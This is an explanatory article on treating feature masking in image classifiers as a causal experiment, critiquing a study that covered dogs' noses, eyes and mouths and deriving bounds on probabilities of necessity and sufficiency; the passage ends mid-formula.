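# Randomised controlled trials on model inputs: masking image features to measure their effect on a classifier's predictions

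## How an experiment on a classifier's input works

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" and "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's scores for labelled images match the labels. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so the makers of a very accurate classifier may not know which parts of an image its scores depend on.

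One way to measure how a feature of an image affects a classifier's prediction is to hide the feature and run the classifier again. Researchers who systematically compare images with the feature hidden to images with it visible are running an experiment on the classifier. In *Causality-Based Feature Importance Quantifying Methods*, Du, Sun and Du (2023) covered the noses, eyes and mouths of dogs in photographs and called their experiments randomised controlled trials, after the standard test of a treatment in medicine. The comparison with medicine is useful but only partly accurate.

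An invented example will help: a classifier that decides from a street photograph whether it is raining. The feature of interest is umbrellas.

### Splits, scores and misleading features

Anyone building the rain classifier would first divide the photographs into training, validation and test splits. They would use the training split to fit the weights and the validation split to make decisions during development, such as when to stop training. They would hold back the test split until the end, then use it to measure how well the finished model does on images that played no part in making it.

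That measurement is valid only if near-copies of an image are all in the same split. In *Fast and accurate view classification of echocardiograms using deep learning*, Madani, Arnaout and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which of 15 standard views of the heart an ultrasound image shows. Their more than 220,000 images came from only 267 patients, and many were frames from the same video. They therefore split the data by patient, with 240 scans for training and validation and 27 for testing. The network classified 91.7% of single test images correctly.

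They also reported the AUC, a common measure in medical imaging. For a given view, the AUC is the chance that a random image showing that view gets a higher score for it than a random image that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; their average was 0.996. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it does not change if a mask lowers every score by the same amount, even when accuracy at a fixed cut-off falls.

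A high test score doesn't show which features produced it. In the street photographs, umbrellas and wet pavement nearly always appear together, so a model that responds only to the pavement will still give its highest rain scores to pictures full of umbrellas. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reduces the problem to a model with two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and data in which the inputs are either both 0 or both 1. In these data the output always equals $x_2$, so it appears to depend entirely on $x_2$. But changing $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed does not change the output.

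A model sometimes depends on the wrong feature. If all the rainy photographs came from a camera that prints its maker's logo in the corner, a model could do well by detecting the logo. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in a dataset but is not what the task is meant to depend on. The test split will not reveal the shortcut if its photographs came from the same cameras. The model can fail under distribution shift, which is any difference between the images it was trained on and those it is tested on.

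### Two outputs for one image

Write $f$ for the trained model and $x$ for a photograph. The photograph has two potential outputs, $f(x \text{ with the feature})$ and $f(x \text{ without it})$, and the difference between them is the feature's effect on the model's output for that photograph. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over $n$ photographs:

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i \text{ with feature}) - f(x_i \text{ without feature})\right]$$

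Suppose three photographs get rain scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.35 with their umbrellas visible, and 0.41, 0.86 and 0.40 with the umbrellas masked. The scores fall by 0.51, 0.02 and −0.05, a mean of 0.16, though the mean alone doesn't show that only the first photograph's score changed much. Masking is the treatment, so the masked images form the treated arm and the intact images form the control arm. The average treatment effect is the mean masked score minus the mean intact score, which is −0.16. If each output is marked right or wrong instead, the average treatment effect is the difference in accuracy between the arms.

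### Why medicine needs a coin

Statisticians call the two quantities potential outcomes. In medicine, only one of them can be observed for each patient, because a patient who has an operation cannot also go without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can instead compare patients who had one treatment with patients who had another, but this can be badly misleading. A classic example in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) compares the success rates of two ways of removing kidney stones.

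| Patients | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The puncture does better overall, but open surgery does better both for smaller stones and for larger ones. This is because 77% of patients with larger stones had open surgery, compared with 24% of those with smaller stones, and larger stones are harder to treat with either method.

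Random assignment makes the treatment independent of the patient's condition. If a coin flip decides each patient's treatment, both groups have similar proportions of patients with large stones. As *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) notes, the two groups then differ only by chance on every trait, observed or unobserved. Matching patients on recorded traits can't guarantee this for unobserved ones. In the framework that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923, which *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) sets out, each patient's two potential outcomes are fixed numbers, and only the treatment assignment is random.

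### Why a trained classifier does not

A trained classifier also has fixed potential outputs, but researchers can compute both. With its weights frozen and any random component switched off, the model always returns the same scores for the same pixels, and researchers can run it on both the intact and the masked photograph. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast with a patient taking a headache pill, noting that on a computer with a fixed random seed, both the treated and the control outcome can be observed.

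This allows a paired design, in which the same image goes through the same trained model with and without the feature, so each photograph is its own control. The street and the light are identical in both arms, whereas random assignment would only make them similar on average. Randomly masking half of the test photographs would still give an unbiased answer, but a noisier one, and it would not show how masking affected the prediction for each photograph. Du and colleagues used the same test dogs in both arms. The random assignment they describe applied to the training and validation images.

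Pairing also makes an unusually strong sort of claim available. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three levels of claim: that A correlates with B, that changing A changes B, and that for this particular input changing A would have changed B. Evidence for one level does not license a claim at the next. They write about the internals of language models, where they consider claims about a particular input largely unverifiable. For a specified mask on the input of a frozen image classifier, checking such a claim means running the program twice. (The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that Du and colleagues went on to bound concern individual cases in this sense.)

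### Masks, fills and shams

All of this assumes that "the photograph without the umbrella" is a definite thing. A mask is a region of an image whose pixels are hidden or replaced, and also the act of hiding them. The fill is what goes in their place. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) the fill is a single value chosen in advance. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) allows a function instead, so that the hidden region can take its pixels from another picture. With $v$ equal to 1 where a pixel survives and 0 where it does not, and $g$ for the fill, the masked image is

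$$x_{\text{masked}} = v \odot x + (1 - v) \odot g,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

The choice of $g$ is part of the treatment. Causal inference normally requires a treatment to have one well-defined version. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives lowering a person's body mass index as an example that fails this requirement, because diet, exercise and surgery all lower it but may have quite different effects on lifespan. Likewise, a black rectangle, a patch of average colour and generated pavement can each remove an umbrella from an image, but there is no reason to expect them to change the rain score equally.

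The black rectangle causes a distribution shift, because the training photographs contained no black rectangles. If the rain score drops, the cause may be the missing umbrella or the rectangle itself. A sham mask, which has a similar size and look but sits where the feature is not, helps to separate the two effects. If covering the umbrella lowers the score by 0.16 and covering an equal area of blank wall lowers it by 0.05, roughly 0.11 is attributable to the umbrella, provided the two rectangles are equally disruptive. They may not be, since a rectangle in the middle of a picture can change a network's output more than one near the edge.

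Madani and colleagues ran what was in effect a sham comparison on their heart scans. They worried that the network might be relying on shortcuts such as border regions, reference markings or the fraction of white pixels, so they put grey masks of various shapes and sizes on the test images. Accuracy fell significantly when the masks covered the heart but not when they covered other parts of the image. This is decent evidence against reliance on the borders and markings, and against the idea that a grey patch anywhere would lower accuracy. Grey could still be more disruptive over the heart for reasons unrelated to anatomy. Some researchers instead deal with unfamiliar masks by training a new model on masked images.

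Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) already treated masking as a causal intervention in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, where they hid a random tenth of the area of chest X-rays. They objected that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels most closely tied to a prediction, establish only a correlation. This seems too harsh on maps built from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. But a tiny change can't establish what happens when a region disappears, and Yang and colleagues were right that this requires removing the region.

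### When the treatment happens during training

Masking the training images is a different experiment, and in this one chance matters again.

Suppose someone hides the umbrellas in a random half of the training photographs, trains one model, and compares its performance on the two halves. Every photograph adjusts the same weights, so each half affects the model's performance on the other, and the photographs are not independent subjects as they would need to be in a simple trial. Statisticians use the term interference when one subject's treatment affects another's outcome. It also arises in vaccine studies, where one person's flu shot lowers an unvaccinated friend's risk. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) identify interference as a central threat to studies that draw many comparisons from a single training run, and note that it has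 received little attention in the literature.

The remedy is to apply the treatment to the training run and count each run as one unit. König and colleagues define the effect of a change $a$ to a training recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, $\mathbb{E}[y(a)] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset)]$. Their ideal experiment trains many models each way and compares the average outcomes. They are concerned with very large models, which are too expensive to train repeatedly, but a laboratory can often train a small image classifier dozens of times. The repetition is worthwhile because a trial with one run per arm has only two units, however many photographs are used in each run.

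Repetition matters because training is partly random. A run typically starts from random weights and processes its images in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same recipe with a new seed yields a somewhat different model. Karimi and colleagues used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks whose training settings were drawn independently at random, which makes each network a randomised unit. All the networks were trained with the same seed, however, so the collection cannot be used to measure how much two runs of the same recipe differ. Karimi and colleagues also point out that testing a changed input takes only one pass through the network, whereas testing a changed training setting requires a full retraining.

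Randomisation has two other uses. Randomly assigning photographs to the splits (or patients, where one patient supplies many images) keeps the test split representative of the collection, so an average effect measured on it applies to more than a hand-picked few images. And if only some training images receive masks, those images should be chosen at random. A researcher who masked umbrellas mainly in dark photographs would also change what the model learns about darkness. Even if the umbrella pictures are chosen at random, nearly all of them show rain, so a black rectangle would become a sign of rain unless dry scenes are given rectangles too.

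### Three questions about one umbrella

"Does the umbrella matter?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ.

An experiment can test whether a trained model uses umbrellas to make its predictions. Researchers mask the umbrellas in the test photographs, run the frozen model on the original and masked versions, and compare the drop in its score with the drop caused by a sham mask. If masking the umbrellas causes a much larger drop, the model uses them.

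The question can also be whether a model trained without umbrellas can still detect rain. Answering this requires training new models on masked photographs and testing them on masked photographs too. Wet pavement may be enough for them to detect rain, in which case accuracy hardly changes. This would not contradict the original model's reliance on umbrellas, since a model trained without umbrellas can learn to use other features instead.

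The question can also be about whether umbrellas have anything to do with rain in the real world. They do not cause rain, and masking cannot answer questions of this kind, because a mask changes the input to a program and not the world outside it. Janzing and colleagues keep the two meanings apart by using separate symbols for the features of the real object and the inputs of the algorithm. To work out the effect of an input on the output, one needs to know only that inputs cause outputs, not what causes what outside the computer.

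In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) examine when an input that affects a model's output also causes the outcome in the world. In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, so raising the sales figure in the input raises the predicted drownings, even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning. They prove that a non-zero average effect on the model's output does identify a direct cause in the world under demanding conditions. The statistical dependencies in the data must mirror the causal structure, the model must reproduce the data's conditional probabilities exactly, no relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. A model that predicts rain from umbrella use fails the last condition, because people open umbrellas in response to rain.

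Cheng and colleagues also offer a more modest interpretation for image classifiers, in which the outcome is the label someone gave the photograph rather than the weather. If the person labelling the street scenes relied on umbrellas, then umbrellas caused the label "rain", and masking them could reveal this. This interpretation still requires the model to have learned the labelling probabilities accurately.

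## Covering dogs' noses, eyes and mouths

Du and colleagues wanted to measure how much a network that recognises dogs depends on the nose, the eyes and the mouth. They ran one trial for each part, measuring how often a network recognised dogs with the whole face visible and how often it recognised the same dogs with that part covered. They turned these rates into importance scores and concluded that the eyes matter most and that the nose and mouth matter about equally.

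The paper seems to have had little influence. As of May 2024 the computer science bibliography dblp listed it only as a preprint. The same researchers don't seem to have followed it up, and nobody seems to have used their scores since. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also scores features by a probability of necessity and sufficiency, but it uses a separate method. The dog trials are still a good first case because the arithmetic is short and nearly every design choice affects what the numbers mean.

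### Which images went where

Du and colleagues used a ten-layer network, with 3,000 photographs of dogs and 3,000 of ten other kinds of animal. They divided the photographs 6:2:2 into training, validation and test splits.

| Images | Dogs | Assignment | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,800 | Random | Natural only |
| Validation | 600 | Random | Natural only |
| Test, control arm | 600 | Every test dog | None added |
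| Test, treated arm | The same 600 | Every test dog | Nose, eyes or mouth covered artificially |

A natural cover is one that was already in the photograph, such as a paw in front of the face. Of the 2,400 dogs in the training and validation splits, 31 had a naturally covered nose, 23 had naturally covered eyes and 45 had a naturally covered mouth, which is about 1% to 2% for each feature.

### The three effects

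The recognition rate is the share of the 600 test dogs that the network labelled as dogs.

| Feature covered | Control | Treated | Drop (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 84% | 75% | 9 | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| Eyes | 81% | 62.5% | 18.5 | 13.5 to 23.5 |
| Mouth | 77.5% | 69% | 8.5 | 3.5 to 13.5 |

The intervals follow from the sample size. If $p_c$ and $p_t$ are the control and treated rates and each arm has $n$ dogs, the standard error of the difference between two independent groups is

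$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)}{n}}.$$

For the nose, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.84 \times 0.16 + 0.75 \times 0.25)/600} = 0.023$, and 1.96 standard errors is 4.5 points. None of the intervals includes zero, so chance in the choice of test dogs is a poor explanation for the drops.

The ranking of the features is less certain. The eyes' effect exceeds the nose's by 9.5 points (interval roughly 3 to 16), so the eyes rank above the nose if this is the only kind of error considered. The nose and mouth differ by 0.5 points (interval roughly −6 to 7), which is weak support for calling them equally important. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, note that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. To show that two quantities are practically equal, they fix a margin in advance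 and check that the 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. Here the margin would have to be more than 6 points, which is most of the nose's or the mouth's effect.

### What pairing would change

These intervals treat the two arms as different groups of dogs. In fact each dog appears in both arms, and a dog that is hard to recognise with its face visible is probably hard to recognise with its nose covered too. The variance of a paired difference, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it for right-or-wrong answers, includes a term for this overlap:

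$$\sigma_D^2 = p_c q_c + p_t q_t - 2\rho\sqrt{p_c q_c\, p_t q_t}, \qquad q = 1 - p.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being recognised uncovered and being recognised covered. The formula gives the interval in the table if $\rho$ is zero, and a narrower one if $\rho$ is positive.

Counting dogs makes this more concrete. Covering the nose reduced the number of recognised dogs from 504 to 450. Let $b$ be the number of dogs that the network recognised only when uncovered and $c$ the number it recognised only when covered. Then $b - c = 54$, and the standard error is

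$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the network lost 54 dogs and gained none, the interval for the nose is 6.7 to 11.3. If it lost 84 and gained 30, the interval is 5.6 to 12.4. If its answers in the two arms were unrelated, it would have lost about 126 and gained about 72, which gives the original interval of 4.5 to 13.5. The recognition rates are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which one happened. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the lost and gained counts, $b$ and $c$, and checks whether they differ by more than we would expect if a fair coin flip decided whether each of these dogs was lost or gained.

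The two counts also help distinguish networks with the same net loss. A network that loses 54 dogs and gains none behaves as if the cover had removed useful evidence, while one that loses 126 and gains 72 behaves more as if the cover had scrambled its answers.

Pairing can make estimates much more precise in practice. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares classifiers' answers to images before and after an alteration. When software made the alterations, pairing cut the variance to about a third, which reduces the standard error by about 40%. With the same reduction, the interval for the nose would be about 6.4 to 11.6. The gain was below 10% for the most extreme alterations, where correctness on the altered images hardly varied.

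Pairing would help even if a different network had classified the images in each arm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using paired differences to compare two language models on the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Pairing makes the estimate of the drop more precise, but it doesn't change the drop or show what caused it.

### What else the cover did

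The training images had no artificial covers, so the network was first exposed to them in the treated arm. The few natural covers in training would have helped little, since a paw looks quite unlike an edited patch. Each measured drop therefore combines the effect of losing the feature with the effect of this distribution shift. Du and colleagues had no sham mask to separate the two, so losing the nose could account for all of the 9-point drop measured when it was covered, or for only a few points.

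A sham would also make the comparison between features fairer. A cover over two eyes may well hide more of the face than a cover over a nose, which could explain some of the eyes' larger effect. A separate problem is that the nose and mouth are close together on a dog's muzzle. Unless the covers were very tight, covering one may have hidden part of the other, which could partly explain why their effects were so similar, at 9 and 8.5 points.

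### The missing cats

Du and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" that is the share of dogs the network missed, for example 16% and 25% in the nose trial. Missed dogs are false negatives, whereas a false positive would be another animal that the network labelled as a dog. The share of missed dogs is 100% minus the recognition rate, so reporting both adds no information. The paper does not give the errors on other animals.

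This gap is serious because a network that labelled every picture "dog" would have a recognition rate of 100%. The rate, and any change in it, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the network labels other animals as dogs. Suppose the network wrongly labelled 20% of the other animals as dogs, and that covering noses reduced this to 11%. The covers would then have lowered the share of pictures labelled "dog" by 9 percentage points in both groups, and the network might still tell dogs from other animals about as well as before. If the figure had stayed at 20% while recognition of dogs fell, the network would have become worse at telling them apart.

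Non-dog images with covered features need their own sham masks. Covering a cat's nose, for example, removes evidence that the animal is a cat, which could make the network more likely to classify the image as a dog.

### One network or several

The control rates in the three trials were 84%, 81% and 77.5%. They would have been identical if one frozen network had judged the same 600 uncovered dogs each time, so either the network or the test images changed between trials. Du and colleagues do not say which changed, or whether a single network judged both arms within a trial.

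The control rates in the three trials differ by up to 6.5 points, which is large compared with the effects of covering the nose (9 points) and the mouth (8.5 points). Drawing a new set of 600 dogs for each trial would produce some spread, but a chi-squared test gives a probability of only about 0.02 that sampling alone would produce one this large. Differences between training runs probably contributed.

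Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much accuracy varies between training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. He trained the same network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. After only 4 passes, the figures were 0.56 and 6.6 points.

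Jordan found that the variation between runs after long training was almost entirely luck with particular test images. A run that did unusually well on one half of the test split did no better than average on the other half. For a task with two classes, he derives that the variance from this luck is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With an error rate of 19% on 600 dogs, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, whereas the three control rates have a standard deviation of 3.3. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that the networks' votes match the true frequencies of the labels, but it suggests that luck with a fixed set of dogs would not explain the spread in the control rates either. The networks may have differed in quality, as Jordan's briefly trained ones did.

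Results could vary more between networks in the treated arm, because photographs of covered dogs differ from those used in training. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He estimated that their underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on familiar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a larger contrast. Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones, so choosing the network with the best validation score would not solve the problem.

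Shifted images do not always have this effect. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two datasets where the shifted score came from a small subgroup. The suggested reason is that the benchmark supplies training images from several sources and a shifted validation split for choosing between models. The dog network had no such help, since its validation images contained no artificial covers.

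How this affects the dog results depends on how many networks there were. If each arm had its own network, and a single rate typically varies by the 3.3-point standard deviation of the control rates, then the difference between two rates has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points and a 95% interval of 9 points either way. The nose effect would be at the edge of the range expected from chance, the mouth effect would be within it, and only the eye effect would be clearly outside it. The 3.3-point figure is estimated from only three rates, so the true interval could be much narrower or much wider.

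If the same network classified the images in both arms, its general quality affects both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. The drop is then a sound measurement of that network's response to the cover. It may not apply to other networks, since training with another seed might produce one that depends more on ears.

More test dogs would not help with this. Knopov and Shvai separate the variance of a run's measured score into a part $\sigma^2$ that comes from the seed and a part $v$ that comes from the test images. If each of two training methods, $A$ and $B$, has $k$ runs with separate test samples, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

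$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + v_A}{k} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + v_B}{k}.$$

A larger test split shrinks only $v$, so shrinking the contribution of $\sigma^2$ takes more runs. In one case study, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of certifying that two methods were equal to within 0.01 AUC. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

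### Was it a randomised controlled trial?

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines a randomised controlled trial as one that randomly assigns participants to a treatment group or a control group. In the dog trials, only the split of images into training and validation sets was random, not the choice of which dogs' features to cover.

The label "randomised controlled trial" fits no better if the networks are counted as the participants. Each trial would then have had only two participants if each arm used its own network, or one if both arms used the same network.

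These trials are better described as paired experiments, which match the two arms more closely than random assignment can. They lacked a placebo, which good medical trials have. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a vaccine trial in which the control participants get an injection of saline, so that they can't tell which group they are in. An uncovered dog is like a participant who gets no injection, so a change in the network's prediction could be due to hiding the feature or to the presence of the cover itself.

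### A corrected protocol

The same 6,000 photographs would support a much stronger experiment at modest cost.

1. Train several networks with the same recipe and the same splits, changing only the seed. Use each network for every arm and every feature, so that it has a single control rate.
2. Make seven versions of each test image, for the 600 dogs and the 600 other animals alike: one intact, one each with the nose, eyes and mouth covered, and one sham for each of those covers. Each sham has the same size, shape and fill as its partner and sits at a randomly chosen place that leaves all three features visible.
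3. Check the images before looking at any predictions, and discard every version of an image if a cover missed its feature or hid another one.
4. Run every network on every version, and record the score for "dog" as well as the final label.
5. Report the results for dogs and for other animals separately, with the number of images whose label changed in each direction.

Each network classifies seven versions of 1,200 images, or 8,400 pictures, which takes little time. Training takes more computation, but still not much for a ten-layer network and 3,600 images.

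For image $i$ and the network with seed $s$, the effect of the feature beyond that of a cover as such is

$$d_{is} = f_s(x_i \text{ with sham}) - f_s(x_i \text{ with feature covered}).$$

Averaging $d_{is}$ over the test dogs gives one effect $\tau_s$ per network. The final estimate is the mean of these effects over the $k$ networks, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{k}$. A confidence interval based on this standard error describes the effect the recipe produces on these 600 dogs. To generalise to other dogs as well, researchers can use a two-level bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the networks and the images and recomputes the estimate each time. Researchers also need the intact images, which are not in the formula, to measure how well each network does normally and how much damage a sham causes.

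The number of seeds should depend on how much the effect varies. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot with perhaps ten seeds to estimate $s$, the standard deviation of the difference between seeds, followed by a power calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, the standard approximation is

$$k \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

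If the nose's effect varied by 3 points between seeds, detecting an average effect of 3 points would take about 8 networks, and detecting one of 2 points would take about 18. (With so few networks it is wise to add one or two.)

Researchers might also want to train networks on covered dogs to find out whether a network can learn the task without seeing noses. They should then use the same seeds for training on covered and uncovered dogs, and take the difference within each seed. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does this with four seeds per setting and shows the result for every seed, so readers can tell a consistent change from one unusual run. It also cautions that an interval from four runs describes variation among those runs, not uncertainty about new photographs.

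Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, already use parts of this protocol. They run a classifier on an image and on a matched copy without one visual cue, such as the background behind a bird, and measure how far the predicted class's score falls. They exclude pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content substantially or left obvious traces of editing. They also exclude pairs in which the score did not fall by more than a set threshold. This last exclusion suits their purpose of tracing how a cue that matters spreads through a network's layers. It would be a mistake in the dog experiment, because dropping the images with small effects would inflate the average effect.

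It would also be worth testing whether the procedure can give the right answer. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) does this for classifiers of skin images by training extra networks with the same architecture and recipe. One learned from shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real connection between image and diagnosis to learn. Others each learned to detect a single visible property, such as strong pigmentation, and a working test should show that they depend on it. For the dogs, one control network could learn from shuffled labels and another could learn to tell visible noses from covered ones. If covering the nose affected the second network no more than a sham did, the covers or the analysis would be at fault.

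## From recognition rates to probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Du and colleagues turned each pair of recognition rates into three feature importance (FI) scores, which they named PN-FI, PS-FI and PNS-FI. Each score is a range. For example, the nose's PNS-FI is 0.09 to 0.25. The formulas come from work on medicine and law. Because researchers can observe both potential outcomes of a frozen network, they can usually replace the range with a count.

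### The three probabilities

Judea Pearl defined three "probabilities of causation" in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how closely data can pin them down. For the dogs, let $x$ mean that the feature is visible and $x'$ that it is covered. Let $y$ mean that the network recognises the dog and $y'$ that it misses it. A subscript marks a potential outcome, so $y_x$ means that the network would recognise the dog with the feature visible, and $y'_{x'}$ that it would miss the dog with the feature covered. Then

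$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad \text{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'}).$$

Among the dogs that the network recognised with the feature visible, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share it would have missed with the feature covered. Among the dogs that it missed with the feature covered, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share it would have recognised with the feature visible. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all dogs that the network would recognise with the feature visible and miss with it covered.

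Tian and Pearl illustrate the difference with a drug that may kill. A court deciding whether the drug killed a patient who took it and died needs PN. A healthy patient who has so far avoided the drug, and is wondering whether to start, needs PS. The two can be far apart because they describe different people, and PNS is a weighted sum of them:

$$\text{PNS} = P(x,y)\,\text{PN} + P(x',y')\,\text{PS}.$$

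### Exogeneity

The formulas Du and colleagues used require exogeneity, which means whether a case has the feature is unrelated to how it would respond to the feature. In symbols, $P(y_x) = P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y_{x'}) = P(y \mid x')$.

In Tian and Pearl's invented figures for the drug, 16 of every 1,000 patients in a randomised trial died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 died without it. From these rates, the formula for exogenous treatments gives only a lower bound on PN of $(0.016 - 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125$. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sources gives a PN of exactly 1, so the drug killed every user who died. The patients who were going to die anyway had all chosen not to take it, which could not be learned from the trial alone.

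In the dog trials exogeneity holds because the same 600 dogs are in both arms, at least if the same network classified both. Du and colleagues instead credit their careful editing of the photographs, which they say removed confounding by the colour, shape and texture of the cover. That is a misunderstanding, since confounding is a difference between the dogs in the two arms, whereas the look of the cover is part of the treatment. An ugly cover would have changed the effect they measured without making the arms less comparable. Exogeneity would be doubtful with natural covers, because a dog with a paw over its nose is probably lying down, and the network may recognise such dogs less often for other reasons.

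### Why two rates fix only a range

The network recognised 504 of the 600 dogs with the nose visible and 450 with it covered. Those totals belong to a table with four unknown cells, two of which are the lost dogs ($b$) and gained dogs ($c$) from before:

| | Recognised, nose covered | Missed, nose covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, nose visible | $a$ | $b$ | 504 |
| Missed, nose visible | $c$ | $d$ | 96 |
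| Total | 450 | 150 | 600 |

Given the totals, choosing $b$ determines the other cells: $a = 504 - b$, $c = b - 54$ and $d = 150 - b$. No cell can be negative, so $b$ must be a whole number from 54 to 150, and each of these values fits the published rates.

All three scores are $b$ divided by something known. Dividing by all 600 dogs gives a PNS of 0.09 to 0.25. Dividing by the 504 dogs recognised with the nose visible gives a PN of 0.107 to 0.298, and dividing by the 150 missed with it covered gives a PS of 0.36 to 1. Tian and Pearl's general result for PNS under exogeneity is

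$$\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')] \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')].$$

Dividing both ends by $P(y \mid x)$ gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by $P(y' \mid x')$ gives the bounds on PS. Tian and Pearl found these bounds by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a quantity under linear constraints. This method also guarantees that the bounds are sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed without more data or assumptions. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) identifies them as Fréchet bounds, the limits on how often two events can occur together when we know only how often each occurs.

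More dogs would not narrow the range. With a million dogs and the same two rates, the nose's PNS could still be anything from 0.09 to 0.25. (Sampling error comes on top of this, and Du and colleagues' ranges do not include it.)

### The scores for the nose, eyes and mouth

The same arithmetic gives the other features' scores, which agree with the published ones apart from rounding.

| Feature | Rate visible | Rate covered | PN | PS | PNS |
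|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.107 to 0.298 | 0.36 to 1 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Eyes | 0.81 | 0.625 | 0.228 to 0.463 | 0.493 to 1 | 0.185 to 0.375 |
| Mouth | 0.775 | 0.69 | 0.110 to 0.400 | 0.274 to 1 | 0.085 to 0.31 |

The lower end of each PNS range is the drop in the recognition rate. The upper end is the share of covered dogs that the network missed, which depends heavily on how good the network is overall. The upper end is higher for the mouth than for the nose, even though the mouth's drop is slightly smaller, because the network recognised a smaller share of dogs in both arms of the mouth trial.

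The upper bound of 1 on PS is even less informative. The bound is 1 whenever the share of covered dogs that the network misses is smaller than the share of uncovered dogs that it recognises, which is true of any reasonably good classifier, whatever the feature.

The drops give some support to Du and colleagues' ranking of the eyes first, but the ranges overlap and so add no further support. For example, a PNS of 0.25 for the nose and 0.185 for the eyes would also fit the published rates. Du and colleagues describe their bounds as tight, which is true in the technical sense of sharp, but the PS range for the nose covers 64% of the scale from 0 to 1.

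### Monotonicity

Assuming monotonicity as well would reduce each range to a single value. Monotonicity means that adding the feature never turns a positive outcome into a negative one. Here it means that no dog is recognised with its nose covered but missed with its nose visible, so $c = 0$. Then $b = 54$ and every score takes the lowest value in its range, giving a PNS of 0.09, a PN of 0.107 and a PS of 0.36.

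Under monotonicity and exogeneity, PN becomes a familiar quantity from epidemiology,

$$\text{PN} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{RR}}, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x')},$$

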